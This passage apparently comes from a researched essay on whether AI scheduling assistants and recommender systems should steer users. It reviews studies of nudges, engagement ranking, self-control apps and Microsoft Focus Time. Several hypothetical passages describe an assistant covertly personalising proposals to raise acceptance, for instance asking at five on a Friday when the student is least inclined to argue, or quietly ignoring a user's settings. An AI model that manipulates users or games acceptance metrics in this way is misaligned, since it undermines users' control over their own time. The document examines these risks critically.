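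The largest effect in the data, 3.08, shows how misleading these numbers can be. It comes from a cafeteria where customers ate more on days when portions were bigger. Everyone who finished their plate got the same score, which left very little variation and inflated the result. Measured by calories for the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. The research methods blog Data Colada concludes that averages across such different studies are meaningless with or without the correction.

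*Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a more recent synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, which together cover 1,638 studies. The average effect of nudges was 0.27, but while one method of correcting for bias leaves this almost unchanged, another reduces it to 0.004. Nudges that change the structure of a choice again have the highest average, at 0.40, though the difference from other kinds could be due to chance.

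Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided missing studies by obtaining the complete records of two organisations that test nudges for governments. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* gives their main results. In 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, apply Data Colada's criticism to the 8.7 figure as well. The lower figure is more trustworthy, but it is weak evidence about calendars because DellaVigna and Linos left out trials that changed a default.

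Nudge trials test something closer to what an assistant does when it sends reminders. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) analyses 123 such trials and reports two large new ones on COVID-19 vaccination. Nudges had less effect on people who had little motivation already. Part of their effect was also to change when and where people acted, rather than whether they acted. In one trial at UCLA Health, a Californian healthcare provider, the estimated effect of reminders shrank as the researchers widened what they counted.

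| Vaccinations counted | Increase from reminders |
|---|---|
| At UCLA Health, within four weeks | 2.8 percentage points |
| Anywhere in California, within four weeks | 1.0 percentage points |
| Anywhere in California, within eight weeks | 0.05 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero |

The same could easily happen in a calendar. If the assistant reminds the student on Saturday to ring their mother, and the student would have rung on Sunday anyway, the assistant will record a successful reminder even though the mother gets no extra call. This is fairly good news for anyone who wants to leave the user in charge, since it suggests that reminders mostly help people do what they already meant to do.

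A drafted week may steer people more than a reminder because it covers everything at once. A user who dislikes it has to move perhaps thirty blocks, and each move creates a new gap to fill. But a draft may steer people less than the defaults in published studies. Many of those involve choices people make only once, such as whether to register as an organ donor, and may never think about again, while a user has to live through the drafted week and will notice its mistakes. The effect of a draft could therefore be larger or smaller than the 0.68 found in default studies. A planner company could measure it by giving half its users a draft and the other half an empty week.

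Hidden steering wouldn't be harmless even if its effect turned out to be small. Dung argues that weak nudges are harder to justify than strong ones, because their benefits are smaller while some of the objections to them are just as strong. For instance, if an assistant moves rest to the top of every draft without mentioning it, the student has the same reason to complain about the secrecy whether or not they rest more. Dung considers the reply that a weak nudge also threatens autonomy less, but doubts that the harm shrinks as much as the benefit.

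Telling the student about the nudge would be more honest but might not change what they do. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that nudges work about as well when people know about them, and better when people already wanted the option. A tired student who read a note saying "this draft favours rest" would probably rest just as much.

### Nudges that learn from each user

All these figures come from nudges that were the same for everyone in a group. Karen Yeung, who studies regulation, introduced the term "hypernudge" in 2017 for a nudge that software personalises and keeps updating. Danaher explains that the software learns from a person's past behaviour and rearranges the options to make that person more likely to pick the one the software's designer prefers.

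A scheduling assistant could learn that a student accepts writing sessions when the draft schedule puts them next to a coffee break, rejects them after sleeping badly, and agrees to almost anything at five on a Friday. It could then choose the timing and layout of each proposal to make the student more likely to accept, and use the student's response to improve the next one.

An invented example shows why studies of ordinary nudges can't rule out a strong effect from personalised ones. Suppose users would normally accept half of the assistant's proposals, and the assistant has ten ways of presenting them. The effect of each presentation varies between users, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and different presentations work best for different users. A trial that gave everyone the same presentation would find no average effect. But an assistant that had learned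 which of the ten worked best for each person would raise average acceptance by nearly 8 points, to about 58%. A personalised system can therefore use the same variation that makes the average hard to interpret. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) confirm in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* that the same nudge can work very well in some conditions and fail in others, although that doesn't show how much its effect varies between people using one app.

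Danaher is less alarmed than Yeung. He thinks hypernudges differ from ordinary nudges only in degree, and that no way of presenting options is neutral. Churches and states have shaped people's choices for centuries, often with far less regard for what those people wanted. Users can also stop using an assistant if they dislike its effect on their lives. But he accepts that someone could take over such a system for their own ends, and that individuals would then need legal protection.

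His argument works best where the personalisation serves the user. It is weaker if the assistant learns only from acceptance, which is the easiest response to record. An assistant optimised for a high acceptance rate would learn to ask at five on a Friday, when the student is least inclined to argue, even if no one at the company had planned this. The student might not think of leaving, because the proposals would seem to be getting better.

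### Letting people change the advice

Users who can edit a draft might still catch its mistakes. In Sele and Chugunova's *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, used short profiles of American high-school students to predict how well each had done in a maths test. They could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction. They chose whether to get advice from a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The advice became one group's answer, while the other group saw it already filled in and could change it.

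| | Advice was final | Advice could be changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over a person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in their predictions, out of 100 | 41 | 48 |
| Average error, in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Being able to change the advice made people more willing to use the model and more confident in the result, but their predictions got slightly worse. They changed the advice 63% of the time, so they weren't simply approving it. But they changed it less often when it was off by at least 26 percentiles (60%) than when the error was smaller (64%), and they also made smaller changes to it.

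An edit button may not be enough to keep the user in charge. A student who moves three blocks in a proposed schedule will feel that the plan is theirs, and may trust it more, without having changed the part that was most wrong.

The loss of accuracy was only 0.6 of a percentile, however, and the task gave people little chance to do better. They had the same information as the model, they were judging strangers in another country's schools, and they never found out whether they were right. A student reviewing a draft schedule for the week often knows things the assistant doesn't, and finds out by the end of the week how well the plan worked.

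The experiment also had a correct answer for every profile. Some parts of a schedule have correct answers too, such as how long a chapter will take or whether the bus arrives before the seminar starts, and the student's corrections to those might well make things worse. But no test score could show that the student was wrong to change the order of the chapter and dinner with the friend. The student could therefore leave the assistant's estimate of eleven hours alone and use the time to decide whether to write the chapter this week at all.

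## Whether following behaviour leaves people worse off

An assistant that leaves every decision to its user still has to choose what to put in the draft schedule. If it learns this from the user's habits, it works much like a social media feed. Feeds are the largest test so far of software that allocates people's attention based on their behaviour. Platforms rank posts for billions of people by predicted engagement, such as clicks, viewing time and return visits.

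Ranking by engagement holds attention. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the platforms. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. When Meta tried partly chronological feeds in 2020, people spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. If choices show what people want, those users lost something they valued. But people who stay off social media altogether for an experiment don't seem less happy, and some seem happier.

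### A model of staying too long

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how people can use something more and benefit less. They compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

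In their model, two decision-makers share one user. The reflective one, called system 2, decides whether to open the app and would leave after seeing enough. The impulsive one, system 1, reacts only to the item on the screen, and if that item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
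- *W* is the outside value, meaning what the user would get from spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective side stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user remains for as long as the impulsive side keeps responding, which is another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of these costs W, because the reflective side gets nothing from it and gives up the alternative. Adding the two parts gives

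session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user doesn't open the app at all.

In an invented example, each item in a student's feed is worth 2, and the time it takes would otherwise be worth 1. If q is 0.8, the student's reflective side stays interested for five items, for a net gain of 5. If p is 0.75, the student then watches three more items and loses 1 on each, which reduces the net gain to 2.

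| Content | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly beyond that | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform changed its content and sessions grew from five items to eight, the platform couldn't tell whether the student's benefit had risen to 8 or fallen to 2. If it kept making the content more moreish, sessions would lengthen to ten items, and then the student would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. They also prove that when only moreishness changes, the content that maximises session length leaves the user with a net value of zero.

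Content that is hard to put down is often better too, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose *v* in the example rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 added to *p*. The net value to the student then rises from 5 to a peak of 6, when *p* is 0.5 and sessions last six items. As *p* increases further, the net value falls, reaching zero when sessions last almost fourteen items.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform is trying to make its users happy. The harm comes from treating session length as a measure of happiness, so a browser add-on built purely to help users would do the same harm if it could learn only from their behaviour. A well-meaning maker of a scheduling assistant could make the same mistake.

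The model treats the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones, which is close to the inner rational agent that Infante and colleagues object to. A student who watches three more videos than planned may have needed a longer break. But *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) argues that behaviour can mislead even when people have no such inner conflict. In the paper's model, a system shows two items at a time and records which one the user picks, if any. Popular items are worth about the same to everyone. Niche items are worth a lot to a few people and slightly less than nothing to the rest, for instance 19 to one person in twenty and −1 to the others.

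Engagement counts each pick once, whether the item was worth 1 or 19 to the user. If the enthusiasts are rare enough, the system gets the most picks by never showing a niche item, so it never identifies them. Besbes and colleagues compared this with a mixed policy, which starts with one item of each type and adjusts to what the user picks. For a platform that planned far ahead, the mixed policy reduced engagement by 0.12% and raised users' benefit by 53%. For a platform that optimised only for the present, it would have reduced engagement by 10.6% and raised users' benefit by 29%. By the same reasoning, an assistant that maximised accepted suggestions might never suggest a choir to the student who would love one.

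### Actual and ideal reading

Both models show how following behaviour could harm people, but neither measures whether it does. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on this with news articles. The experiment separated what people actually wanted to read from what they would like to want to read, which the paper calls their ideal preferences.

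First, 898 people rated 52 posts about articles on both scales and said how likely they were to read each article now or save it for later. The researchers then trained two sets of models to use people's answers on 42 posts to predict their preferences for the other ten articles. The first set predicted actual preferences, and the second predicted ideal preferences. Then 6,488 new people responded to the 42 posts, and each received a recommendation for one of the ten articles. It was the article the first set predicted they would most want to read, the one the second set predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one.

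Both kinds of tailored recommendation beat the random ones on every measure. But the two sets of models picked the same article for many people, so the comparison between them uses only the 2,504 people for whom the picks differed.

| | Matched to actual preferences | Matched to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
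| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

All ratings are on a seven-point scale. The models of actual preferences were more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and the models of ideal preferences were more likely to recommend personal finance tips. People chose and enjoyed the first kind of article more, but felt better off after reading the second. A hedonist who counted only pleasure while reading would therefore prefer the scandal story, while someone who cares about what people want their lives to be like would prefer the finance tips.

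Everyone had to read the recommended article, including those who had said they would rather have one picked at random. This kept the comparison fair, but outside an experiment people skip articles that don't appeal to them. A rough correction is to count a skipped article as no benefit, which is 1 on the scale. People's average gain in feeling better off is then almost the same for both kinds of recommendation, at 1.14 points per recommendation with actual preferences and 1.16 with ideal ones. For time well spent, actual preferences do better, by 1.49 to 1.30.

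So the advantage of aiming at ideals seems to depend on people following the recommendation. A designer with that aim would have reason to give the assistant more authority, because an hour already in the calendar is harder to skip than a suggested article. That extra authority is worrying if the assistant has misjudged the user's ideals, and Khambatta and colleagues' models were far from exact. The article the models ranked first was among a person's actual top three at least 55% of the time.

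The experiment also made ideals fairly easy to follow. The researchers chose the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed. Among the people who had supplied the training ratings, switching from the actual pick to the ideal one would have lowered the actual-preference rating by about 4 points out of 100 and raised the ideal-preference rating by about 15. Giving up a quiet evening to work on a thesis is probably a bigger sacrifice. Each person also read only one short article and answered straight away. Finance tips can make someone feel better off within two minutes, but nobody checked whether the readers later saved any money.

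### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied a working platform instead of an experimental one. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

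The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after the algorithm's tweets, but also slightly happier. When Milli and colleagues asked readers whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall (by 0.06). They clearly preferred the recent ones only when the tweets were political (by 0.18).

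This is a milder verdict than the two-system model might suggest. Following behaviour served Twitter's users about as well as a plain chronological list, and failed them mainly on one emotional subject. A calendar that learned from habits might likewise handle most of a student's week well but do badly with a few activities, such as email, where urgency or mood strongly influences what the student does.

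Milli and colleagues built a third list for each user from the ten tweets that the user had most wanted to see. It contained less anger, more happiness and less hostility between political sides than the algorithm's list. Most of the drop in hostility came from leaving out attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The list was also less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they avoided most of this imbalance.

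The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, and nobody used the new list day after day. Still, stated preferences about meetings have their own bias towards agreeable company. A student who rated every meeting and let an assistant keep only the favourites might soon stop seeing the supervisor who finds mistakes in their work.

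*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports less of this bias in a small study of Americans aged 18 to 24. Each participant had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react naturally. They then divided ten coins among posts from the same categories, according to how much of each category they would want in an ideal feed. People gave more coins to reliable sources but didn't react to them more often. In interviews, 20 participants arranged posts into an ideal feed for an imaginary user. They put reliable sources near the top and mixed political views about as much as a feed ranked by engagement did.

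Kim and colleagues excluded four people who showed no gap between their coins and their reactions, so the study can't show how common such gaps are. The participants were also arranging a feed for somebody else, and it is easier to recommend a balanced mix of news or a sensible bedtime to an imaginary person than to follow that advice oneself.

### Replacing engagement with something better

If behaviour is an unreliable guide, a designer might instead rank by what seems good for people. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried this for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. They gave 9,386 people a browser extension that either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds alone or re-ranked them in one of five ways. Some versions promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and one added news from reliable sources.

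The new rankings made people slightly less hostile to the other party, by about 0.03 standard deviations. People spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Their wellbeing didn't measurably change, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially in the versions that added news or posts that contradicted political stereotypes. The extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones, so the full effects may be larger. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that users always gain when software stops optimizing for engagement. Stray and colleagues had a social goal that few users had asked for, much as an employer might set up an assistant to encourage more contact between departments.

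Other researchers let users choose the goal. In Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues' *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), a language model labels posts by which of 19 basic human values they express, such as caring, achievement or tradition. Users give each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the software ranks their X feed by the weighted total. This resembles a scheduling assistant that asks its user for weights. The researchers tested whether people could tell that the weights had changed their feed.

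In the first experiment, 141 people looked at pairs of feeds and tried to pick the one ranked by a value they held strongly. They were right 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. They recognised their feed 73% of the time if they had changed one weight and 62% of the time if they had changed several. The four people tested on "dominance" always recognised the feed ranked for it, but people did no better than chance with "interpersonal conformity". Recognising a feed also doesn't show that a person benefits from it.

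The drop when moving from one weight to several matters for calendars because any realistic schedule balances more than one priority. If people struggle to see the effect of their own settings in twenty posts, they may also struggle to see it in a week of thirty blocks. A student who had raised the weight on rest might not notice that the assistant was ignoring that setting.

Users may not know what to ask for. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this the articulation gap. They asked 400 people to describe a feed they would like, then try again. A language model interviewed half of them about what the feed was for, which topics it should cover and what sort of posts to avoid. The other half got written advice on the same points. Software built a feed from each description, and people compared their two feeds without labels.

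| | Interview | Written advice |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the new feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the feed from their first description | 29% | 28% |

The interview seems to have helped because it raised cases people hadn't thought of. Similarly, someone who asks a planner for "time to focus" may not realise they meant after breakfast until it suggests seven in the morning. But almost three in ten people preferred the feed based on their first, unaided description. People who had been interviewed also gave lower ratings to posts in both of their feeds, perhaps because they had a clearer idea of what they wanted. A planner that interviewed its users well could therefore get more complaints even if its schedules were better.

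El Malki and colleagues followed 15 people for several weeks as they built feeds on the social network Bluesky from written instructions. The users felt more in control and found posts they would otherwise have missed, but some found the work tiring, and several responses pointed towards mixing such feeds with ones based on engagement. In *CTRL-Rec* (2025), 19 users of the film site Letterboxd valued being able to steer recommendations in ordinary language. They didn't report significantly more effort than with the usual controls, but a study this small could easily have missed a difference.

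### The cost of correcting an algorithm

People who don't want to write instructions can try to teach an algorithm through their behaviour, for instance by skipping things they would half enjoy. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the trouble. Suppose a user can get a tempting item worth r(tempting) or a better item worth r(better). The tempting one holds attention longer, and enough other users prefer it that the algorithm offers it by default. The user can change this only by refusing it, which means going without for a while. Refusing pays only if the user looks far enough ahead:

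horizon > r(better) / (r(better) − r(tempting))

The horizon is roughly the number of future recommendations the user takes into account. If the better item is worth 10 and the tempting one 8, the user has to look more than five recommendations ahead to turn down the tempting one. If the tempting one is worth 9.5, the user has to look more than twenty ahead. People who look less far ahead keep accepting the tempting item, so the algorithm keeps offering it.

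A button for showing disinterest lowers the burden, even if pressing it takes some effort. Suppose that effort subtracts 1 from the user's utility, and people spend twice as long on the tempting item, worth 8, as on the better one. In Shirali's model, the required horizon then falls from 5 to 3.5, because the user can signal a preference without refusing the tempting item every time. The model assumes that the algorithm interprets every signal correctly.

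"Not interested" buttons on real platforms are less dependable. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 people said they used the button, and two of them noticed that it often took several attempts to have much effect. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), an audit of TikTok, found that in most runs, pressing "not interested" reduced videos on an unwanted topic more than skipping them did. In one experiment, it reduced them to about the number that an account with no personalisation would see. But cooking and fitness videos later returned twice on accounts that had used the button, and every time on accounts that had only skipped them.

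In a calendar, the tempting item might be a moderately useful weekly meeting. If an assistant learned only from refusals, the student would have to miss several such meetings, and perhaps annoy the people in them, before it stopped accepting more. The student could instead tell the assistant "fewer of these" in one sentence, which would work as long as the assistant still followed the instruction a month later.

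### What carries over to calendars

People can stay too long on a feed only because there is always another post. A calendar has limited hours and a limited list of tasks, and the seminar starts at three o'clock whether or not the student has finished with email. This makes the worst case in Kleinberg and colleagues' model less likely for the calendar itself. It remains possible during the hour the student has set aside for email, because new messages keep arriving. Agents that offer help unasked, such as OpenAI's dots, could also produce an endless supply of suggestions.

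A scheduling assistant also has information that a feed lacks about what its user would otherwise have done with the time. The thesis is on its task list, with a deadline, so the assistant can make at least a rough estimate of the outside value, *W*, and point out that an extra hour of email came out of writing time.

The maker's incentives also depend on how it earns money and who pays. Social media companies mostly sell advertising and earn more when people stay longer, whereas a planner that charges a subscription earns nothing from an extra hour in the app. Participants in Khambatta and colleagues' study said they would pay 35 cents more a month for recommendations matched to their ideals. This suggests that a subscription planner could profit from serving those ideals, though the sum is small and nobody had to pay it. At work, the employer often pays, and may be happy with a calendar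 full of meetings.

None of this helps if the company judges its assistant by how many proposals people accept. Suppose a student accepts 90% of proposed email sessions and 60% of proposed writing sessions, but a writing session is worth three times as much to them. A proposal to write is then worth twice as much, on average, as a proposal to do email. But a company testing two versions of its planner would see a higher acceptance rate for the version that proposed more email, and would probably release that version to everyone. It could find the mistake by asking a few hundred users on Friday which hours of the week they were glad to have spent as they did.

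## Whether limits and protected time help people

A student who looks back on Friday and regrets the hours spent on email may want a better plan for next week and software that makes it harder to abandon. A commitment device is a limit that someone sets now to restrict what they can do later, and developers have built hundreds of them for phones and computers. Calendar software has a milder version called protected time, where it books hours in advance for an activity the user has chosen, usually focused work.

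In trials of both, people usually do spend their time differently. The evidence that they feel better for it is much weaker.

### From feedback to a lock

Self-control tools differ in how much effort it takes to ignore them. Suppose a student has set aside nine to eleven to work on a thesis but opens their inbox at half past nine.

| Force | Phone app that works this way | What it would mean for the student |
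|---|---|---|
| Feedback | MyTime shows how long the user has spent in each app | A note shows that email has taken twenty minutes of the writing time |
| Reminder | Wellspent fills the screen until the user chooses to quit or continue | A message asks whether to go back to the thesis |
| Delay | One Sec adds a short breathing pause before an app opens | The inbox opens after a wait |
| Block | Phone Dashboard closes an app when its daily limit runs out | The inbox stays shut until eleven |

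*Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (Lea Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on tools for reducing smartphone use. MyTime reduced daily use in a randomised trial with college students, and One Sec reduced Instagram use in a study that compared the same people with and without it. But people often ignore gentle notifications when tempted, and strict blocking can make them feel controlled, so they stop using the tool.

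### Eighty reminders a day

Wellspent, an iPhone app, is an attempt at a middle course. Users pick the apps they find problematic, set a daily limit and decide how long a session can last before a reminder appears. They also choose the reminder's tone and an activity they would rather be doing. They must dismiss each reminder but can then keep scrolling.

Mertens and colleagues tested the app Wellspent in 2023. Of the 120 people who registered, 33 never installed it and 17 didn't finish the first questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned half of the remaining 70, whose average age was 26, to receive its reminders. The trial began with a baseline week, followed by a week with reminders switched on and a week in which people could choose whether to keep them. Only 45 participants supplied complete phone records of their daily minutes on their most problematic app, usually Instagram.

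| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reminders | 77 | 54 | 46 |
| Without reminders | 59 | 59 | 63 |

Reminders reduced use of the app by about 29 minutes a day in the researchers' statistical model. The size of the effect depends on the comparison, because the group with reminders happened to start 18 minutes higher. Its use fell by 31 minutes while the other group's rose by 4, a difference of 35, but in week 3 it used the app only 17 minutes less than the other group.

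The trial's main outcome was a scale of problematic social media use with six questions, including one on how often it has hurt someone's job or studies. Scores fell slightly more in the group that got reminders, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A single question about problematic phone use did show an improvement, though the researchers had not registered it as an outcome in advance. People's confidence that they could control their use rose about equally in both groups.

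Wellbeing didn't clearly improve either. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* (Brockmeier, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) found no significant overall effect on wellbeing, mood or stress in the same participants. Those most troubled by their phone use at the start reported a larger drop in stress, but this was the only positive result from four such tests, so it may be due to chance.

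The app showed 19,522 reminders in the second week, or about 80 per person per day. A bug may have caused some of these, since users complained that dismissed reminders came back. Users left the app within a minute after about a third of the reminders and overrode the rest. They still cut down overall, so a high rate of overrides doesn't prove that a tool is failing or that the user has changed their mind. A calendar assistant might wrongly infer that a student who dismissed two out of three prompts to write no longer cared about the thesis.

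By the third week, 18 of the 70 participants (26%) had dropped out, ten with reminders and eight without. The reminders don't seem to have made many people quit, at least in so short a time. Between 23 and 25 of the 35 people with reminders kept them on when they no longer had to (the two papers give different counts).

Both papers list Wellspent GmbH, the company that makes the app, as an author affiliation, and the company gave participants a free year of the premium version. This is a reason for caution about the favourable results. It is less of a concern for the unfavourable ones, which include the outcome the trial was mainly designed to test.

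### Limits that people set for themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a far larger trial with a stricter tool. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install Phone Dashboard, an Android app built for the experiment. A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. When the time ran out, Phone Dashboard closed the app, and any change to a limit took effect only the next day.

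Over 12 weeks, people who could set limits spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media, YouTube and web browsers than people who couldn't, a reduction of 16%. Everyone could see their own screen time in Phone Dashboard, so the reduction was the effect of adding limits to that feedback. Only 5.6% of participants dropped out after learning which group they were in.

The limits were also popular. Although nobody was paid to use them, 78% of people set limits tight enough to affect their use and kept them through the final weeks. About 4% used an option to turn them off for good. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks, which suggests they expected to need it. They may still have underestimated that need, since people in the comparison group repeatedly predicted about 4% less use than they went on to have, even when reminded of their recent totals.

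A planner would probably get a weaker result if users had to find the same feature in a settings menu. The surveys helped people choose limits that matched the screen time they said they wanted, and Allcott and colleagues suspect that this guidance increased the effect.

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), by the same researchers, compares the trial's effects on use and wellbeing. Limits raised wellbeing by 0.04 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Some participants were also paid $2.50 for every hour they cut. They reduced their use by 56 minutes a day for three weeks, and their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better and felt less distracted. Neither limits nor payments had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. Both reduced habits that bothered people, such as staying on the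 phone longer than intended or losing sleep because of it.

### Why an hour saved may add little happiness

Other experiments on social media use have found similarly small effects on wellbeing. *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep* (Maerevoet, Van de Casteele and colleagues, 2025) cites Christopher Ferguson's meta-analysis of 27 of them. The average effect was 0.088 standard deviations, again small enough to be due to chance.

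Most trials couldn't detect an effect that small. A simple comparison would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. With 35 in each group, as in the Wellspent trial, the difference would have to be about 0.67 standard deviations for the same chance. So the lack of a clear gain in small trials makes a large gain unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one.

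Maerevoet and colleagues' own trial was also small. They recruited 71 students in Belgium who used social media for at least two hours a day, and 67 finished. After a two-week baseline, 35 of them had a limit of 30 minutes a day for two weeks, which they could divide among apps as they liked. The apps shut down when the time was up, but messaging apps such as WhatsApp stayed available. The limit did not improve self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep or emotional wellbeing compared with the students who carried on as usual. The researchers set the limit, and it was much stricter than most people would choose.

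A trial in Austria had a better result. In *The influence of smartphone reduction on heart rate variability* (Dale, Haider and colleagues, 2025), 111 students who used their phones for at least three hours a day either carried on as usual or tried to stay under two hours a day for three weeks. Those who cut down reported less depression and stress, better sleep and greater wellbeing, though they knew they were cutting down and may have expected to feel better. Their stress returned to its earlier level after the three weeks. No software enforced the target, but students had to upload weekly screenshots of their screen time.

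Fitness tracker data from the same weeks was less encouraging. Among the 45 students with usable data, heart rate variability fell while they were cutting down, which can be a sign of physical stress. During those weeks it was also lower in students who craved their phones more. Dale and colleagues compare this to withdrawal. The analysis only compared students with themselves at other times, so something else about those weeks could be responsible. Still, people may feel better about their lives and also find a limit a strain.

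Saved time may add so little partly because people already got some value from the time they spent on the apps. Allcott and colleagues estimate that people in their trial would use these apps 48 minutes a day less if they had no self-control problems. Over three weeks, this overuse comes to almost 17 hours, and they put the loss from it at $4.62 per person, or only about 28 cents an hour.

A tool can reduce overuse without making people much better off. Someone with perfect self-control would stop scrolling when the next minute was worth exactly as much as the best alternative. The first minute past that point is therefore only slightly worse than the alternative, and the gap grows gradually with later minutes. A tool that removes half an hour of overuse replaces something mildly enjoyable with something a little better. The gain may also be hard to detect in a questionnaire about a person's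 whole life, because 22 minutes is about 2% of a waking day.

What people do instead of using their phones also matters. Wellspent's users could name an alternative such as reading or exercise, but the app couldn't make sure they did it. *Engaging in physical activity instead of (over)using the smartphone* describes a two-week experiment that compared spending an hour less on the phone each day with exercising for half an hour more. Cutting phone use did more for mental health than exercise did. Doing both had much the same longer-term effect as cutting phone use alone, but seemed to make the early craving easier to bear.

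A scheduling assistant has an advantage over a phone limit because it can also fill the time it frees. If it keeps the student out of the inbox from nine to eleven, it can schedule thesis work for those hours. The gain could then be larger than 28 cents an hour, since most students would value a finished chapter more than that. It could also take longer to appear, because two hours of difficult writing won't necessarily make the student happier that week.

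### Focus time at work

The closest evidence on calendars comes from Focus Time, a Microsoft feature that books up to four hours a day for focused work in a user's Outlook calendar. It marks the user as busy and can silence chat and email notifications. The user can still open the inbox, so it restricts them much less than a block on a phone does.

In *Focused Time Saves Nine*, Das Swain, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) first studied 27 workers who already had automatically protected time and found that they mainly used it for focused work. The researchers then ran a randomised study of 89 workers who had never had it. By their own account, those who got it performed better, had more resources for doing their jobs and were more deeply immersed in their work.

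The study also looked at what workers did on their computers. Das Swain and colleagues report that people with protected time rearranged their activities and did less work activity overall. Shamsi Iqbal, a co-author at Microsoft Research, gave a slightly different account in a company forum post, *Research evidence of the benefits of using Focus Time in the workplace* (stiqbal, 2023). She wrote that the total volume of work did not change, but people did less of it after hours. It's unclear which account is right. The difference matters because it is easier to persuade an employer to protect workers' time if they do the same work at better times than if they do less work.

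Iqbal's post also reports that people did 8–11% more coding in Focus Time than in other parts of their calendar, including time they had blocked for themselves. People would be expected to code less in meetings, so the increase over self-blocked time is more interesting, though they may have used the two kinds of block for different work.

In *Focus Time*, Saha and Iqbal (2023) followed a smaller group for longer. They screened 1,579 people, found 47 who were eligible and willing to try the feature, and picked 25 of them at random. For six weeks, 15 used Focus Time and 10 did not. Three people dropped out in the first two weeks, and the researchers replaced them from the same pool.

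People with Focus Time reported less stress at the end of each week than the others did (2.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9) and found it easier to detach from work, though both groups worked about the same number of hours. These weekly results are less certain than they look, because the statistical tests appear to treat each weekly answer as independent. Twenty-five people answering six times give 150 answers, but someone with a stressful job is likely to report stress every week.

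Saha and Iqbal also compared people's answers before and after the six weeks. Nine of the 27 measures improved significantly among Focus Time users, which is more than chance would normally produce. But some measures improved almost as much among people without Focus Time.

| Average change over six weeks | With Focus Time | Without |
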